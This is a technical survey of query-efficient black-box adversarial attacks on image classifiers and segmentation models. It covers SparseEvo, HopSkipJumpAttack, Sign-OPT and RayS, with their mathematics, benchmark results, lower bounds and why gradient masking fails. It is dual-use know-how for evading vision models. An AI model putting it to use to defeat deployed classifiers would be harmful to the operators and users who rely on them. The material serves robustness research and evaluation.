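A sparse attack changes few pixels. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) presents SparseEvo, which restores many whole pixels with each query to reduce the number of queries needed. The same three researchers had previously developed RamBoAttack.

SparseEvo describes a candidate by a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per pixel. A one means the pixel comes from the starting image, and a zero means it keeps its original value, so the attack never searches for new colours. For a 224 by 224 image, the list has 50,176 entries, a third as many as the coordinates the Pointwise Attack has to consider.

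The attack keeps a population of ten candidates, all adversarial. It creates each by taking the starting image and restoring a random 0.4% of the pixels. Every later round uses one query:

1. Pick two candidates at random, excluding the best one, and mix them by taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability.
2. Take the best candidate and restore every pixel that is a zero in the mixture.
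3. Restore a further random share of the pixels that are still changed. This is the mutation, and the share is 0.1% for targeted attacks on photographs.
4. Query the model. If the result is adversarial and closer to the original than the worst candidate, it replaces that candidate.

"Closer" here means closer in L2 norm. The aim is to minimise L0, but Vo and colleagues found that L2 worked better than L1 as a guide.

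Under these rules, SparseEvo eventually turns from an evolutionary search into a random search. A new candidate contains only some of the best candidate's changed pixels, so it is always closer to the original. If it is adversarial, it becomes the new best. After ten such successes, new candidates have replaced the entire starting population, and every member contains all the changed pixels of the current best. Mixing two members then has no effect, so the search continues only through mutation, which restores a small share of the remaining changed pixels at a time. This is consistent with the results of Vo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where population size had little effect on performance and mutation rate had more.

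SparseEvo can reach the same dead ends as the Pointwise Attack because it cannot change a heavy pixel again after restoring it. Vo and colleagues tried a mutation that could change restored pixels again, but it made the attack slightly slower.

### SparseEvo against the Pointwise Attack

Vo and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using the image network ResNet-50. In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, the Pointwise Attack changed a median of 0.16% of pixels, or about 80 pixels, and SparseEvo changed 0.08%, or about 40. With 5,000 queries, the Pointwise Attack's median fell to about 60 pixels, while SparseEvo's stayed at about 40.

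In targeted attacks, with five target classes per photograph, the Pointwise Attack still changed 99.75% of pixels after 20,000 queries. SparseEvo changed 0.76%, or about 380 pixels.

Simple arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the Pointwise Attack's result. A colour pixel counts as restored only when all three of its coordinates have gone back. If each of q queries restores one randomly chosen coordinate, the share of pixels still changed is about

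1 − (q/150,528)³.

This gives 99.97% after 10,000 queries and 99.77% after 20,000, close to the measured medians of 99.97% and 99.75%. The attack therefore succeeded at almost every step but ran out of queries long before finishing its first pass. The comparison shows that the attack is too slow for this task, but not how few pixels it would have left changed if it had finished.

SparseEvo's first mutations restore about 50 whole pixels, or 150 coordinates, per query. If each success restores 0.1% of the pixels that are still changed, about 3,000 successes would reduce the changed share to the 5.1% that Vo and colleagues measured after 10,000 queries. Roughly 70% of SparseEvo's queries could therefore fail, and it would still be much faster than the Pointwise Attack.

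To make the Pointwise Attack more competitive, Vo and colleagues also let it restore several coordinates per query. The table shows the mean share of pixels still changed in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs.

| Coordinates restored per query | 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original attack) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 99% | 94% | 81% | 35% |
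| 16 | 94% | 64% | 45% | 40% |
| 32 | 71% | 54% | 50% | 42% |
| 128 | 74% | 67% | 61% | 52% |
| SparseEvo | 26% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

Large groups make faster progress at first but then stall. Suppose the attack could restore each remaining coordinate with probability p, independently of the others. A group of n coordinates passes the test with probability pⁿ, so a query restores npⁿ coordinates on average. With p = 0.99, groups of 8 restore 7.4 coordinates per query and groups of 128 restore 35. With p = 0.9, groups of 8 still restore 3.4, but groups of 128 restore almost none. As the attack removes the unnecessary changes, p falls and the best group size shrinks.

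Groups of 8 did best at 20,000 queries partly because a complete pass with them takes 18,816 queries, so the attack had just finished its first. Groups of 16 complete a pass in 9,408 queries and improved little after 12,000. SparseEvo restores whole pixels and reduces its group size in proportion to the number still changed. The modified Pointwise Attack did neither, so this test does not show how much each advantage contributes.

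SparseEvo's lead was smaller on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The two attacks were about equal after 200 queries, and SparseEvo was ahead after 500.

Vo and colleagues also used SparseEvo to compare ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on 100 photographs. In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries and at most 0.4% of pixels changed, the transformer's accuracy was 25% and ResNet-50's was 5%. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries and a 2% limit, ResNet-50 did better, with an accuracy of 67% compared with 20% for the transformer. With 20,000 queries, both fell to about 2%.

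Attacks designed for the L2 norm work poorly as sparse attacks. Vo and colleagues modified HopSkipJumpAttack so that after every round it restored as many pixels as a binary search allowed. On CIFAR-10, the modified attack still changed an average of 94% of pixels after 20,000 targeted queries, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo. Each new round changes the whole image again and undoes much of the progress.

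### Choosing the group size during the attack

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, let a learning algorithm decide how to group the coordinates as the attack proceeds. RLGPA rebuilds its groups after at most 32 queries, and each group contains 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the coordinates still changed. It also chooses how to order the tests. It can start with the smallest changes, with the groups whose changes are largest on average, or with groups that have a good record. For the last option, it gives each coordinate the score

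(accepted tests + 1) / (all tests + 2),

where a test counts if the coordinate was in the group. Coordinates that often belonged to successful groups get high scores, and the attack tries groups with high average scores first. A small neural network selects the ordering and group size from information such as the remaining budget and recent success rate, and it keeps learning from one image to the next.

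Zhou and colleagues also reran the two older attacks. The table compares their medians with those of the 2022 study, for ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50.

| Attack and queries | Pointwise, 2022 | Pointwise, 2026 | SparseEvo, 2022 | SparseEvo, 2026 | RLGPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 2,000 | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| Untargeted, 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
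| Targeted, 10,000 | 99.97% | 74.64% | 5.11% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| Targeted, 20,000 | 99.75% | 65.64% | 0.76% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

The two studies have conflicting results for untargeted attacks. In the 2026 test, the Pointwise Attack had a lower median than SparseEvo, although SparseEvo got below 1% on more of the images (87.5% against 80% after 5,000 queries). Part of the difference may come from the units. The 2022 figures are shares of pixels, while the 2026 figures are shares of coordinates, which favours an attack that can change only one of a pixel's three colours. But SparseEvo changes whole pixels, so its share is the same in either unit, and its untargeted median was still about three times as high in the 2026 study as in the 2022 one. The implementations, settings or starting images must therefore have differed.

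The same is true of the targeted Pointwise results. An attack that starts with every coordinate changed and restores one per query would still have at least 93% of them changed after 10,000 queries. The version that reached 75% must have restored several at once or started closer to the original. SparseEvo is far better in both studies for targeted attacks on photographs, but its advantage in untargeted attacks is uncertain.

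RLGPA had the lowest median in every row of the table, but it needs enough queries to do well. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, it changed 8.7% of coordinates, while SparseEvo changed 2.1%. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA changed 0.85% and SparseEvo 1.81%. σ-zero, a recent gradient-based attack, did considerably better than RLGPA on the photographs, with medians of 0.01% for untargeted attacks and 0.09% for targeted ones.

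The learned planning made little difference in a test of 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks. The full system left a median of 24.5 changed coordinates, while a fixed rule that always used the success scores and the middle group size left 25.5, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). Keeping the same groups throughout the attack raised the median to 128. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rebuilding the groups and remembering which tests succeeded, which an attacker could do without a neural network.

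### Sparse attacks on models that label every pixel

In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) extended sparse decision-based attacks to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. They adapted the Pointwise Attack and SparseEvo by counting an input as adversarial when the share of pixels with a new label exceeded a threshold. Their own attack, SegPAR, works in the opposite direction, starting from the original image and adding changed pixels. It uses a learning algorithm that searches the region of each class separately.

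Adding pixels is practical against a segmentation model because each query returns a label for every pixel. If a change raises the number of flipped labels from 400 to 500, the attacker can see progress that a classifier's single label would not show. Query counts for segmentation models are therefore not comparable with those for classifiers.

Song and colleagues measured damage by mean intersection over union, which compares predicted regions with the true ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. On Cityscapes street scenes, the segmentation network DeepLabv3 scored 0.798 without an attack. After about 1,000 queries, the Pointwise Attack reduced the score to 0.433 by changing 5.7% of pixels, SparseEvo to 0.228 with 5.4%, and SegPAR to 0.101 with 3.3%. On SegFormer, a transformer-based network, SparseEvo no longer did more damage than the Pointwise Attack (0.602 against 0.594), although it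 changed half as many pixels. SegPAR reduced the score to 0.341.

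## How later attacks find the direction of the boundary from labels

Even when the Boundary Attack rejects a step, the label shows which side of the boundary the new point is on. HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, collects many such labels around one boundary point and combines them to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. The attack then takes one long step in the estimated direction instead of many short random ones.

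### One round of HopSkipJumpAttack

The attack starts from an input that already has an adversarial label. Round t then runs as follows:

1. Run a binary search along the line from the current input to the original x*, and keep the adversarial end of the last interval. This point, x, lies just past the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, query the model at each point x + δu_b, and compute the average v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b. Here φ is 1 for an adversarial label and −1 otherwise.
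3. Step outwards from x, deeper into the adversarial region, along v. The first step tried has length D/√t, where D is the distance from x to x*. Halve it until the new point is adversarial.
4. Run the binary search again from the new point, which starts the next round.

The number of directions B is 100√t in round t. The probe size δ is D/d, where d is the number of coordinates. The binary search stops when its interval is d^(−3/2) times the length of the line, which takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The attack therefore uses most of its queries to compute the average. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 50 rounds on CIFAR-10.

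The outward step increases the distance from the original, and the binary search that follows then reduces it to less than it was before the step. In the earlier flat example, the original is at the origin, the boundary is where the first coordinate equals 6, and the current point is (6, 8, 0, …, 0), at distance 10. If the attacker knew the exact normal, (1, 0, …, 0), the first step, of length 10, would lead to (16, 8, 0, …, 0). The line from there to the origin crosses the boundary at (6, 3, 0, …, 0), at distance 6.7. Two more rounds would bring the distance to 6.2 and then 6.1, close to the minimum of 6. From the same starting point, a fairly lucky step of the Boundary Attack only reduced the distance to 9.998.

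### Why the average points along the normal

Let n be the normal of length 1 that points into the adversarial region, and suppose that x lies exactly on a flat boundary. A probe x + δu is adversarial when u has a positive component along n, so φ(x + δu) = sign(n·u). Split u into its component along n and a remainder w that is perpendicular to n:

u = (n·u) n + w.

Multiplying by the label gives

φ(x + δu) u = |n·u| n + sign(n·u) w.

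The first term always points along n, because multiplying by the label reverses every draw that points away from n. The second term is equally likely to be w or −w, because (n·u)n + w and (n·u)n − w are equally probable draws and receive the same label. Over many draws, the second terms cancel and the first terms add up. The expected value of the average is E|n·u| times n, where E|n·u| is about √(2/(πd)) when the dimension d is large.

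For a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.014, so each probe has only a small component in the right direction, and almost all of its length lies in a random one. The attack works only because the small components all point the same way.

### How many queries a direction costs

The same split gives the precision of the estimate. After B probes, the contributions along the normal sum to about B√(2/(πd)). The perpendicular parts behave like a random walk of B steps, each about 1 long, and sum to a vector of length about √B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

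B√(2/(πd)) / √(B² · 2/(πd) + B) = √(r/(1 + r)), where r = 2B/(πd).

The cosine is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. With B = 100 queries, it is about 0.14 for d = 3,072 and 0.02 for d = 150,528. Solving for B gives the number of queries needed for a desired precision.

| Cosine with the true normal | Queries | CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) | 224 by 224 photograph (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
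| 0.1 | 0.016d | 49 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.52d | 1,600 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 6.7d | 20,600 | 1,000,000 |

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, proved an exact formula for the expected cosine of a closely related estimate that uses random directions perpendicular to one another. The result is close to √(2B/(πd)). For 100 queries on CIFAR-10, the formulas for perpendicular and independent directions agree to two decimal places, but the gap grows as B approaches d. With 3,072 queries, perpendicular directions give a cosine of 0.80 and independent ones 0.62, because independent draws partly repeat each other. Perpendicular directions cannot exceed 0.80, because B cannot exceed d and each label gives only the sign of n·u, not its size.

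HopSkipJumpAttack does not get close to a precise estimate within a normal query budget. In its fiftieth round on CIFAR-10, it uses about 700 directions, and its estimate has a cosine of 0.36 with the true direction. On the photograph, the cosine in the same round is 0.05.

### Why a poor estimate can still be useful

If a flat boundary lies at distance h from the original image, a ray from that image whose direction has cosine k with the boundary's normal reaches the boundary at distance h/k. A typical random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute value, so a ray along it meets the boundary at around 70h, or never if it points away from the boundary. A ray along a direction estimated from 100 queries meets it at about 7h.

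How much one round helps depends on how close the current point is to the original. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance 6, a boundary point 100 away from the original has a cosine of 0.06. One round from there, with 100 probes and a step of length 100, reduces the distance to about 42. From the point at distance 10, where the cosine is already 0.6, the same procedure increases the distance to about 11.9, because the step of length 10 goes mostly sideways. A step of length 1.5 would have reduced the distance to 9.9, but the attack shortens a step only when the label is wrong, and here the label is right. Later rounds use more probes and shorter steps, and the expected distance falls below 10 again after about nine rounds and 2,100 queries.

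The long early steps therefore suit an attack that starts from noise or an unrelated image. Chen and colleagues compared several rules for the step length on CIFAR-10, including constant steps and a grid search, and D/√t did best. An attacker with a good starting point, such as an adversarial example transferred from a substitute model, may do better with shorter steps.

Some evidence also suggests that an attack can succeed with only part of the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SignHunter, a score-based attack that estimates only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of coordinates was enough to fool models on more than 70% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

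### What the theorems about HopSkipJumpAttack prove

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems, each about a different part of the method. Their convergence theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient of the margin function S, which points along the normal at the boundary. It also assumes that there are two classes, that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary. Without the last condition, the normal might not be defined at some boundary points.

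Let ρ_t be the cosine of the angle between the line from x* to the current point and the gradient there. If the step length in round t is D · t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1, then

0 ≤ 1 − ρ_t ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The line back to the original thus becomes perpendicular to the boundary, which is the condition for a stationary point, where no small sideways move changes the distance to first order. The closest adversarial input is a stationary point, but so is every local minimum, and the theorem does not say which one the attack reaches. The theorem also does not strictly cover the attack as Chen and colleagues run it, because the rule D/√t corresponds to q = ½, just outside the permitted range.

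The theorem on bias covers the estimate from labels. On a curved boundary, a probe almost parallel to the boundary can get the wrong label, because the curvature outweighs its small component along the normal. If the gradient of S changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average v satisfies

cos∠(E[v], ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

As δ shrinks, fewer probes fall into the doubtful zone and the bias vanishes. Because of the factor d², δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. With the default δ = D/d, the dimension cancels and the bound becomes roughly 1 − (9/8)(LD/‖∇S‖)². This bound is useful only if D is small compared with ‖∇S‖/L, the distance over which the gradient can change by its own length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the default setting works far from the original.

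A smaller δ would reduce the bias further, but the binary search leaves x slightly inside the adversarial region, and probes too short to cross the boundary all get the same label. With the default settings, the gap between x and the boundary is at most δ/√d, the typical distance that a probe moves along the normal. At the maximum gap, about 84% of probes are adversarial and 16% are not.

Such an imbalance adds noise, and the theorem on variance deals with a correction for it. The attack subtracts the average label φ̄ from every label before it multiplies by the direction, and divides by B − 1 instead of B:

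v′ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

The expected value stays the same. The variance falls whenever the expected label differs from zero by clearly more than about 1/√B. For large B, the correction removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the square of the expected label. With an 84 to 16 split, the expected label is 0.68 and the variance falls by nearly half. (The printed theorem gives four times this share, because its formula mixes labels coded as 0 and 1 with labels coded as −1 and 1. The proof gives the smaller figure.)

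No theorem combines these parts into a guarantee for the complete attack, with noisy estimates and a limited number of queries. The smoothness assumption also fails for many networks, such as ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces and bends exactly where one unit switches between these two states. The estimate has no bias if the probes are short enough to stay within one flat piece. At a bend, it averages over the pieces that the probes reach. The attack also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient, so it evidently does not need the smoothness that the theorems assume.

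The L∞ version uses the same average but keeps only the sign of each coordinate. It then returns to the boundary by clipping every coordinate to a shrinking range around its original value, instead of moving along a straight line.

### Distance along a ray: OPT and Sign-OPT

A different family of attacks searches over directions from the original image. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, define, for any direction θ,

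g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x* + λθ/‖θ‖ is adversarial.

The attacker then searches for the θ that minimises g. For the flat boundary at distance 6, g(θ) is 6 divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the normal. The label changes abruptly as an input moves, but g usually changes gradually as the ray turns, even for decision trees, whose output is piecewise constant. The attacker can therefore use standard methods for minimising a function whose gradient is unavailable. These methods can fail where a ray just grazes a bump in the boundary, because a slight turn makes the ray miss the bump and g jumps to the distance of a farther crossing.

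Their attack, OPT, first measures g by testing points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, then refines the crossing by binary search. Later measurements start from the previous value and move in steps of 1% until they bracket the boundary. To estimate the gradient of g, OPT turns the ray slightly and measures the change:

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u,

where u is a random Gaussian direction and β = 0.005. One such estimate is very noisy, so OPT averages 20 of them before it moves θ, and chooses the length of the move by a line search. It starts from the best of 100 random directions. If g is smooth, the number of iterations needed to bring its gradient below a tolerance τ is of order d/τ². But an iteration is expensive, because every measurement of g needs a binary search of its own.

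*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removes most of these binary searches by using a single query to find whether g rises or falls. The attacker turns the ray to θ + εu and tests the point at the old distance g(θ). If that point is adversarial, the boundary along the new ray is no further away than before, and the sign is −1. If the model returns the original label, the sign is normally +1. The gradient estimate is the average of sign × u, typically over 200 directions. Sign-OPT then moves θ against this estimate and measures g once by binary search.

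The calculation for HopSkipJumpAttack shows why it is more efficient to keep only the sign of each change and discard its size. With q exactly measured changes, the cosine between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + d)). With q signs, it is about √(r/(1 + r)), where r = 2q/(πd). An attacker therefore needs only π/2, or 1.57, times as many signs as exact measurements to reach the same cosine. If each measurement of g takes ten queries, 200 queries give either 20 measurements and a cosine of 0.08 on CIFAR-10, or 200 signs and a cosine of 0.20.

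HopSkipJumpAttack probes in all directions around a boundary point and estimates the whole normal, while Sign-OPT probes on a sphere around the original and so estimates only the sideways part of the normal. At the point (6, 8, 0, …, 0) in the flat example, the direction that reduces g fastest is (0.8, −0.6, 0, …, 0), which is also the best direction for a sideways step of the Boundary Attack. At the closest boundary point, the sideways part is zero, so the signs no longer indicate a useful direction.

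The researchers also tried SVM-OPT, which uses the labels more carefully by looking for a direction that agrees with every observed sign. It solves the same optimisation problem as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points. In their experiments, SVM-OPT needed about as many queries as the plain average, so they mainly used the average.

Cheng and colleagues prove that Sign-OPT converges in a limited sense. They assume that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, and that the noise in the gradient estimate is symmetric with a single peak. After T iterations with Q directions each, the expected length of the gradient of g is of order

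√d/√T + d/√Q.

More iterations shrink the first term but not the second. The second term stays small as the dimension d grows only if Q grows in proportion to d². For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, d/√Q is about 217, so the theorem guarantees little at the settings the attack uses. The attack's good results in practice must come from something this worst-case analysis does not capture.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum, which carries part of earlier moves into the next one. They prove that the gap to the minimum shrinks as 1/T² for an idealised version, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Both rates assume that g is convex, which is hard to satisfy because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, and such a function can be convex only where it is constant.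 The theorem explains why momentum might help, but it doesn't guarantee this rate on real decision boundaries.

### RayS: flipping signs without a gradient

RayS, an untargeted attack for the L∞ norm, does not estimate a gradient at all. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, restrict the search to directions in {−1, 1}^d, which change every coordinate by the same amount, up or down. These directions point to the corners of the box that an L∞ limit allows. Earlier experiments with PGD had found that its adversarial examples mostly lie at such corners. There are still 2^d directions, so the attack searches them greedily:

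1. Start with the direction in which every sign is +1, and record the smallest distance found so far along any ray, the best radius.
2. Flip the signs in one block of coordinates.
3. Query the model once in the new direction, at the best radius.
4. If the result is not adversarial, undo the flip and go on to the next block. If it is adversarial, keep the flip and find the new, smaller radius by binary search.

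The single query in step 3 is the same test that Sign-OPT uses. Sign-OPT averages passes and failures into an estimate, while RayS drops directions that fail and runs a binary search only on those that pass. RayS also needs no step size or probe size.

On a flat boundary, flipping one sign at a time finds the best possible direction. A ray in the sign direction s reaches the boundary at an L∞ distance of h/(n·s), where n is the boundary's unit normal and h is the Euclidean distance to the boundary. A flip therefore helps exactly when the coordinate's new sign matches the sign of the normal there, whatever the other signs are. Once some direction reaches the boundary, d checks, one per coordinate, settle all the signs. The attack also needs a binary search after every successful flip.

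On a curved boundary, the best sign for one coordinate can depend on the signs of the others. Chen and Gu prove only that, with enough queries, the one-coordinate version ends in a direction that no single flip can improve, though flipping several signs together might. The Pointwise Attack's stopping rule gives the same kind of guarantee, with the same weakness.

Like the Pointwise Attack, this version is too slow for large photographs because it checks every coordinate separately. RayS therefore starts with large blocks of coordinates and halves them at each stage, so that stage s has 2^s blocks. This relies on the best sign often being the same for neighbouring pixels. When it differs, the pixels' effects offset each other, which Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation. Suppose a block has two coordinates, where the normal's components are 0.3 and −0.2, and both signs are currently +1.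 The block contributes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to n·s. Flipping both signs gives −0.1, so the attack rejects the flip, although flipping only the second would give 0.5. The attack finds this improvement only when it reaches smaller blocks.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that links RayS to the true gradient. If an attacker draws at least ln(1/p) · e^(Cdζ²) random sign vectors, for some constant C of at least 1, one of them will have a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient, with probability 1 − p. If C = 1, an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws. The averaging estimate reaches that cosine with 49 queries. The theorem covers random draws, but RayS builds each direction from the last successful one, so we can infer little from the figure about how many queries RayS needs.

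### Lower bounds on the number of queries

The results so far describe what particular attacks achieve. Proofs that no attack can do better are rarer, and they depend heavily on what the attacker has to find.

Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and four co-authors note in their work on convex classifiers that no search along a single line has a better worst case than binary search, which takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up, to narrow an interval of length G to length η. An attacker therefore can't improve on the binary searches in HopSkipJumpAttack and OPT without some idea of where the line crosses the boundary.

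The same work shows that attacking a classifier can take far fewer queries than reconstructing it. When one of the two classes forms a convex region, the number of queries needed to learn the whole boundary can grow exponentially with the dimension. Finding an adversarial input whose L1 distance is close to the minimum takes only polynomially many, because the attacker needs to know the boundary well in just one place.

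Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove lower bounds for a more demanding task. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input, and these perturbations must cause at least half of the errors that someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. Since q yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^q different outcomes, the attacker needs many queries if no single set of perturbations works against more than a small share of the classifiers that training might have produced. In symbols, for a failure probability κ,

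q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P),

where P is the largest probability, over the random training set, with which any fixed set of perturbations succeeds.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel line segments, with a similar target for the share of errors, and find that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training points. For a network with quadratic units that separates two concentric spheres, it must grow in proportion to the dimension. Neither result guarantees that attacking an individual input takes many queries. A nearest-neighbour classifier's errors depend on the training points nearby, so an attacker targeting one input can ignore training points further away. They mention attacks on a given point as a separate question.

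Their counting argument does give a useful limit for the problem that HopSkipJumpAttack solves in each round. Suppose the boundary is flat, the attacker knows one point on it, and the normal is equally likely to point in any direction. After B answers, the attacker can have reached at most 2^B different estimates. The directions that have a cosine of at least 0.5 with any one estimate make up at most (3/4)^(d/2) of all directions. For an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.5, the product of these two numbers must be at least ½, so B must be at least about 0.21d. That is 640 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 31,000 for the photograph. Simple averaging needs 0.52d queries, or 0.39d with perpendicular directions, so no method could save more than about 60% of the queries that simple averaging uses.

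An attacker can get below this limit only by knowing something about the normal in advance. The gradients of image classifiers tend to vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, which is also why RayS can use blocks. An attacker can therefore draw the random directions from a smaller space of smooth patterns. One version of the attack by Xu and colleagues uses a space of 9,408 dimensions for photographs with 268,203 coordinates. With 100 queries, the estimate has a cosine of 0.08 with the part of the normal that lies in the smaller space, compared with 0.015 for an estimate in the full space. The smaller space gives a better result if its cosine with the normal is more than about 0.19, which is the cosine a randomly chosen space of that size would have. The gain therefore depends entirely on the normal being smoother than a random direction. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based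 Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the same average of labels and random directions in the latent space of an image generator, where a short list of numbers describes each picture.

A substitute model can supply even more information. If its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true gradient, an attacker would need about 21,000 queries to estimate an equally accurate direction from labels alone for a 224 by 224 photograph. The attack by Ma and colleagues measures how well the substitute's gradient fits the target and weights it accordingly, so the attack combines transfer-based and decision-based methods.

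## Why hiding the gradient does not hide the boundary

A decision-based attack uses only the label function φ, so a defence can affect it only by changing labels. Many defences instead change the scores that determine the labels. Suppose a defender replaces the margin function S with h(S), for any increasing function h with h(0) = 0. Then h(S) is positive exactly where S is positive, so φ has the same value at every input and the decision boundary does not move. An attacker who runs the Boundary Attack on both models with the same random seed gets the same labels, takes the same steps and ends with the same adversarial example. The same holds for the Pointwise Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and RayS.

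The gradient does change. It becomes h′(S)∇S, and the defender can make the factor h′(S) almost anything:

| h(S) | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1,000S | 1,000 times larger everywhere |
| tanh(1,000S) | Almost zero except very close to the boundary |
| S³ | Zero on the boundary |
| Cube root of S | Infinite on the boundary |

A score-based attacker can lose as much information as a gradient-based one. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, a small change raised S from −0.20 to −0.05. With h(S) = tanh(1,000S), both values round to −1, so the scores reveal no more than the label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence of this type, which shapes the gradient information an attacker can recover from a model's scores. The paper reports lower success rates for score-based attacks with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.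 Such a defence does nothing against a decision-based attack wherever it leaves the label unchanged.

The most common example of h is a change of scale. A network computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). With two classes, S = tanh(g/2), where g is the other class's logit minus the original class's. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes this to tanh(50g). With more classes, the new margin does not depend only on the old one, but the classes keep their order, so the label stays the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used this property to attack a defence that had appeared robust to PGD. The attack rescaled the logits to restore the gradient while searching for adversarial images, and this rescaling could not affect the predicted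 class.

With two classes and exact arithmetic, rescaling would not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and h′(S)∇S has the same signs as ∇S whenever h′(S) is positive. PGD fails in practice because computers round very small numbers to zero, so the coordinates lose their signs.

The invariance argument is exact only for two models that give every input the same label. Most defences also retrain the network, process its input or add randomness, all of which can move the boundary. The new boundary may lie further from the original image, which is real robustness, or it may have more local minima that can trap a random walk. A decision-based attack can therefore still fail, though not for lack of a gradient.

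### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They sorted the causes of obfuscation into three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the model is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Athalye and colleagues bypassed this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They ran the real model forwards, but replaced the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For a defence that returns nearly the same image, such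 as JPEG compression, the substitute can be the identity function.

A decision-based attacker needs no substitute model, because the encoded model still returns a label for every input. But the encoding turns the boundary into a staircase, and very short probes rarely cross a step. In a ten-level encoding, each step is 0.1 wide. At a distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJumpAttack's default probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.000005, so on average only 0.14 values out of 3,072 would cross a step. The labels then depend mostly on the one value that the binary search left at the edge of a step, and the attacker learns little about the others. Longer probes would average over many steps. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report success against a model with binarised inputs, so coarse encoding does not completely block attacks.

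Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model or its preprocessing. One of the nine defences resized each photograph to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros. PGD then computes the gradient for one random draw, while the model makes its next prediction with another. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The invariance argument does not hold for such defences, because the same input near the boundary can receive different labels and φ is no longer a fixed function. A binary search can then continue in the wrong half of its interval, although an attacker can compensate with more queries.

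Randomised defences also make gradient masking hard to detect. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had come to treat Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as a sufficient test for masking. They argue that defences based on random noise can mask gradients without showing these signs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often arise in defences that repeat a computation many times. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each input towards images that are likely under the model, then classifies the result. Differentiating through this many-step process is like differentiating through a very deep network, and the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. A decision-based attacker receives only the final label, so the number of steps makes no difference. However, an adversarial example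 for the bare classifier may be classified correctly after PixelDefend has modified it, so the attacker has to query the complete system.

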